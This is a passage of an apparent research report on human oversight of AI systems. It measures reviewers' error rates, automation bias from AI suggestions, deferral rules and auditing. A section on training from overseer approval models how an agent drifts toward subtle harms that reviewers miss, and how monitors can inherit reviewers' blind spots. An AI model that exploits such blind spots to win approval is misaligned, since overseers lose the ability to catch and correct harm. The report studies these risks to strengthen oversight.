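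| Condition | All 122 items | 46 items the AI had right | 76 items the AI had wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4 | 43.5 | 19.3 |
| Two suggested answers | 38.3 | 60.9 | 24.6 |
| Smaller questions | 26.3 | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| AI alone | 37.7 | 100 | 0 |

Suggested answers made people as accurate as the AI, mostly because people accepted the correct ones. When the AI was wrong, they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and the gain on those items was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting the question lowered accuracy overall, although the paper's introduction describes both kinds of help as improvements. Splitting helped on long documents and on factual questions that require combining several facts. It failed on all 17 deception items because the AI split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question. For one chat in which a tutor was pushing a malicious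 link, the AI wrote ten questions about gardening. Neither kind of help improved deferral on the full test set, where the best scores were 69.3% and 69.2%.

Stronger models than GPT-5-mini have appeared since and could change these results in either direction. A better model makes fewer mistakes for people to correct. People were right on 29% of GPT-5-mini's errors, so if a new model made half as many errors and people were right on the same share, the 8.9% would shrink to about 4.5%. A better model's confidence might also be a more reliable sign of when it is wrong, which would help the rule find the remaining mistakes that people could correct.

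The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence about newer Sonnet and Gemini models. Sonnet's confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, but the deferral rules still gained nothing on average. People's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so a human remains a more useful partner for an AI than another AI is. However, Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so their figures overstate how often people could correct a strong model in ordinary work.

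### When the AI's advice changes the overseer

Premise 6 is that the matrix still holds once the AI uses it. Firms often measure their reviewers while they work alone and then give them an interface that shows the AI's opinion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on how people judge such opinions. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The first three tables were the treatment, and the researchers scored participants on the other seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

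In this report's terms, accepting a wrong suggestion is a miss and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. This requirement changed both rows of the matrix, but accuracy barely differed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it.

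Misses also depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. An overseer's sensitivity therefore changes whenever a new model makes a different mix of mistakes. Among participants surveyed a week earlier, those who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions than the sceptics did.

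Some of the results favour premise 6. People's habits were fairly steady over a session of ten items. They judged the last seven suggestions much the same way whether the first three had all been right or all wrong, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference either. But every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether a matrix measured without AI help stays accurate once people get help.

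The best evidence for that comparison again comes from Shi and colleagues. Their unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while committees who saw Sonnet's three likeliest answers were right on 20.6% of them. On the items that Sonnet got right, the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with this help, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. The other form of help, which used Gemini, had a similar effect. These were separate groups without documented random assignment, but the pattern matches the May 2026 study. A firm that kept using the matrix estimated from unassisted reviewers would misjudge its reviewers' errors and wrongly treat them as independent of the AI's. Deferral would not fix this. When Shi and colleagues let a rule choose between each assisted person's answer and the model's, accuracy on Sonnet's errors was still 7.2 points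 lower than with unassisted people.

Overseers also change with practice. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters in a later round, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Deferral still worked, reaching 90.3%. The evidence display that had helped before no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, ratings and confidence now made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target". Relying on an old matrix would have meant underrating these raters and sending them too few sentences. It would also mean overrating the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let more dangerous commands through late in a session.

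The firm should measure the matrix under the conditions in which it will be used, with the same interface and selection of cases. Where possible, the reviewer should give a verdict before seeing the AI's, which also keeps the two sets of mistakes closer to independent. Jain and colleagues' second round of experiments, which used less practised raters than a later round, suggests a compromise for cases too hard to judge unaided. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong.

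### Training on an overseer's approval

The stakes are higher if the overseer's verdicts also train the AI system, because training makes approved behaviour more common and disapproved behaviour rarer. If the overseer consistently misses some kind of harm, that harm goes unpunished, and the system can drift towards it without anyone intending this. Jain and colleagues describe the general risk as rewarding behaviour that only looks good.

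In a simple model of how the drift would look to a firm, an agent starts with 100 harmful habits, 50 blatant and 50 subtle. The overseer catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. After each round, training removes every flagged habit and keeps the rest.

| Round | Blatant habits | Subtle habits | Flagged | Overseer's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0.60 |
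| 2 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 7.8 | 0.31 |

By round 3, the harm that the overseer flags has fallen by 87% and actual harm by 75%. A firm that still assumed a sensitivity of 0.60 would estimate that 13 harmful habits remained, when there are 25. These results are optimistic because training in the model can remove habits but never create or strengthen them.

Correcting the overseer's verdicts with the matrix doesn't remove the drift. In the running example, an approved action has a 4.5% chance of being harmful and a flagged one a 57% chance. If a firm rewarded the system according to those probabilities instead of the raw verdicts, every approved action would be assigned the same 4.5% chance of harm, whether it was harmless or a subtle harm the reviewer missed, so the system would still do best by getting approval. The reward can separate those two cases only with information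 from outside the reviewer, such as a monitor with different blind spots or a replay of the action.

The monitor can inherit the reviewer's blind spots if the firm scores or trains it against the reviewer's labels. In the running example, the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, but a firm that took the reviewer's labels as the truth would conclude that it misses 42%, because nearly half of the actions that the reviewer flags are safe. A firm that knows the reviewer's error rates can use them to estimate the monitor's, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* does for AI judges. This correction gives wrong answers if the reviewer's error rates are out of date, and it assumes that the reviewer and the monitor make independent mistakes.

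### What measuring again can and cannot do

By re-estimating the matrix during training, the firm learns how far the overseer's sensitivity has dropped. It can then trust approvals less, stop handing over the cases the overseer now gets wrong, or pause training. If the firm re-measured the sensitivity in the example each round, its estimate of remaining harm would stay right on average.

The obstacle is getting harmful examples that resemble the current ones. Planted actions test only the kinds of harm someone thought to plant, and by round 3 nearly all the harm is hard for people to notice. Methods that compare raters without true labels do no better, because raters who all miss the same subtle harm agree with each other and so look accurate.

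Replaying a random sample of approved actions can reveal harm that nobody anticipated, as long as the replay would expose it, but this takes many replays. If the firm checks 300 approved actions and finds no harm, up to about 1% of approved actions could still be harmful at 95% confidence, or 1,000 out of 100,000.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar position for AI judges. It shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agent behaviour it reads, so they don't in general carry over from one agent to another. Its protocol corrects for the judge's errors only where the calibration data cover the new agent and the judge's verdicts are informative, and otherwise reports a range. It also audits a random sample of cases with known selection probabilities and tracks the results with a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often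 someone checks it. The paper leaves a trial with real agents and live AI judges to future work. The reasoning applies equally to human judges, and an agent in training is in effect a new agent after every update.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have estimated a human overseer's confusion matrix without true labels and then used it to oversee a current language model. Several recent papers do part of this, including two that model the errors of AI raters rather than human ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a Dawid–Skene model to the yes-or-no verdicts of a panel of AI judges without true labels, and uses it to measure how uncertain each final verdict is. It uses agreement with the majority vote to decide which class is which, so it would fail if most judges were misled. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*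 (2025) uses a related model to estimate a language model's own error rates from its repeated judgements of the same items.

Some other work includes a person but doesn't estimate that person's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few expert labels with many from an AI judge to estimate how often a model fails, and it treats the expert as always right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* allows for human error but takes the error rates as given. L2CU, which matches new users to profiles, does estimate people's error matrices from consensus labels, but it works on images and uses simulated answers in testing.

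The data for the missing experiment already exist. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 human judgements on safety-related items, with three people per item in each condition and a reference answer for every item. A researcher could hide the reference answers, estimate the raters' matrices from the judgements alone, and use them to decide when to defer. The reference answers would then show whether the estimates were right and whether the rule beat the AI. Shi and colleagues haven't released the judgements, to protect the raters' anonymity, so for now only they could run this experiment.
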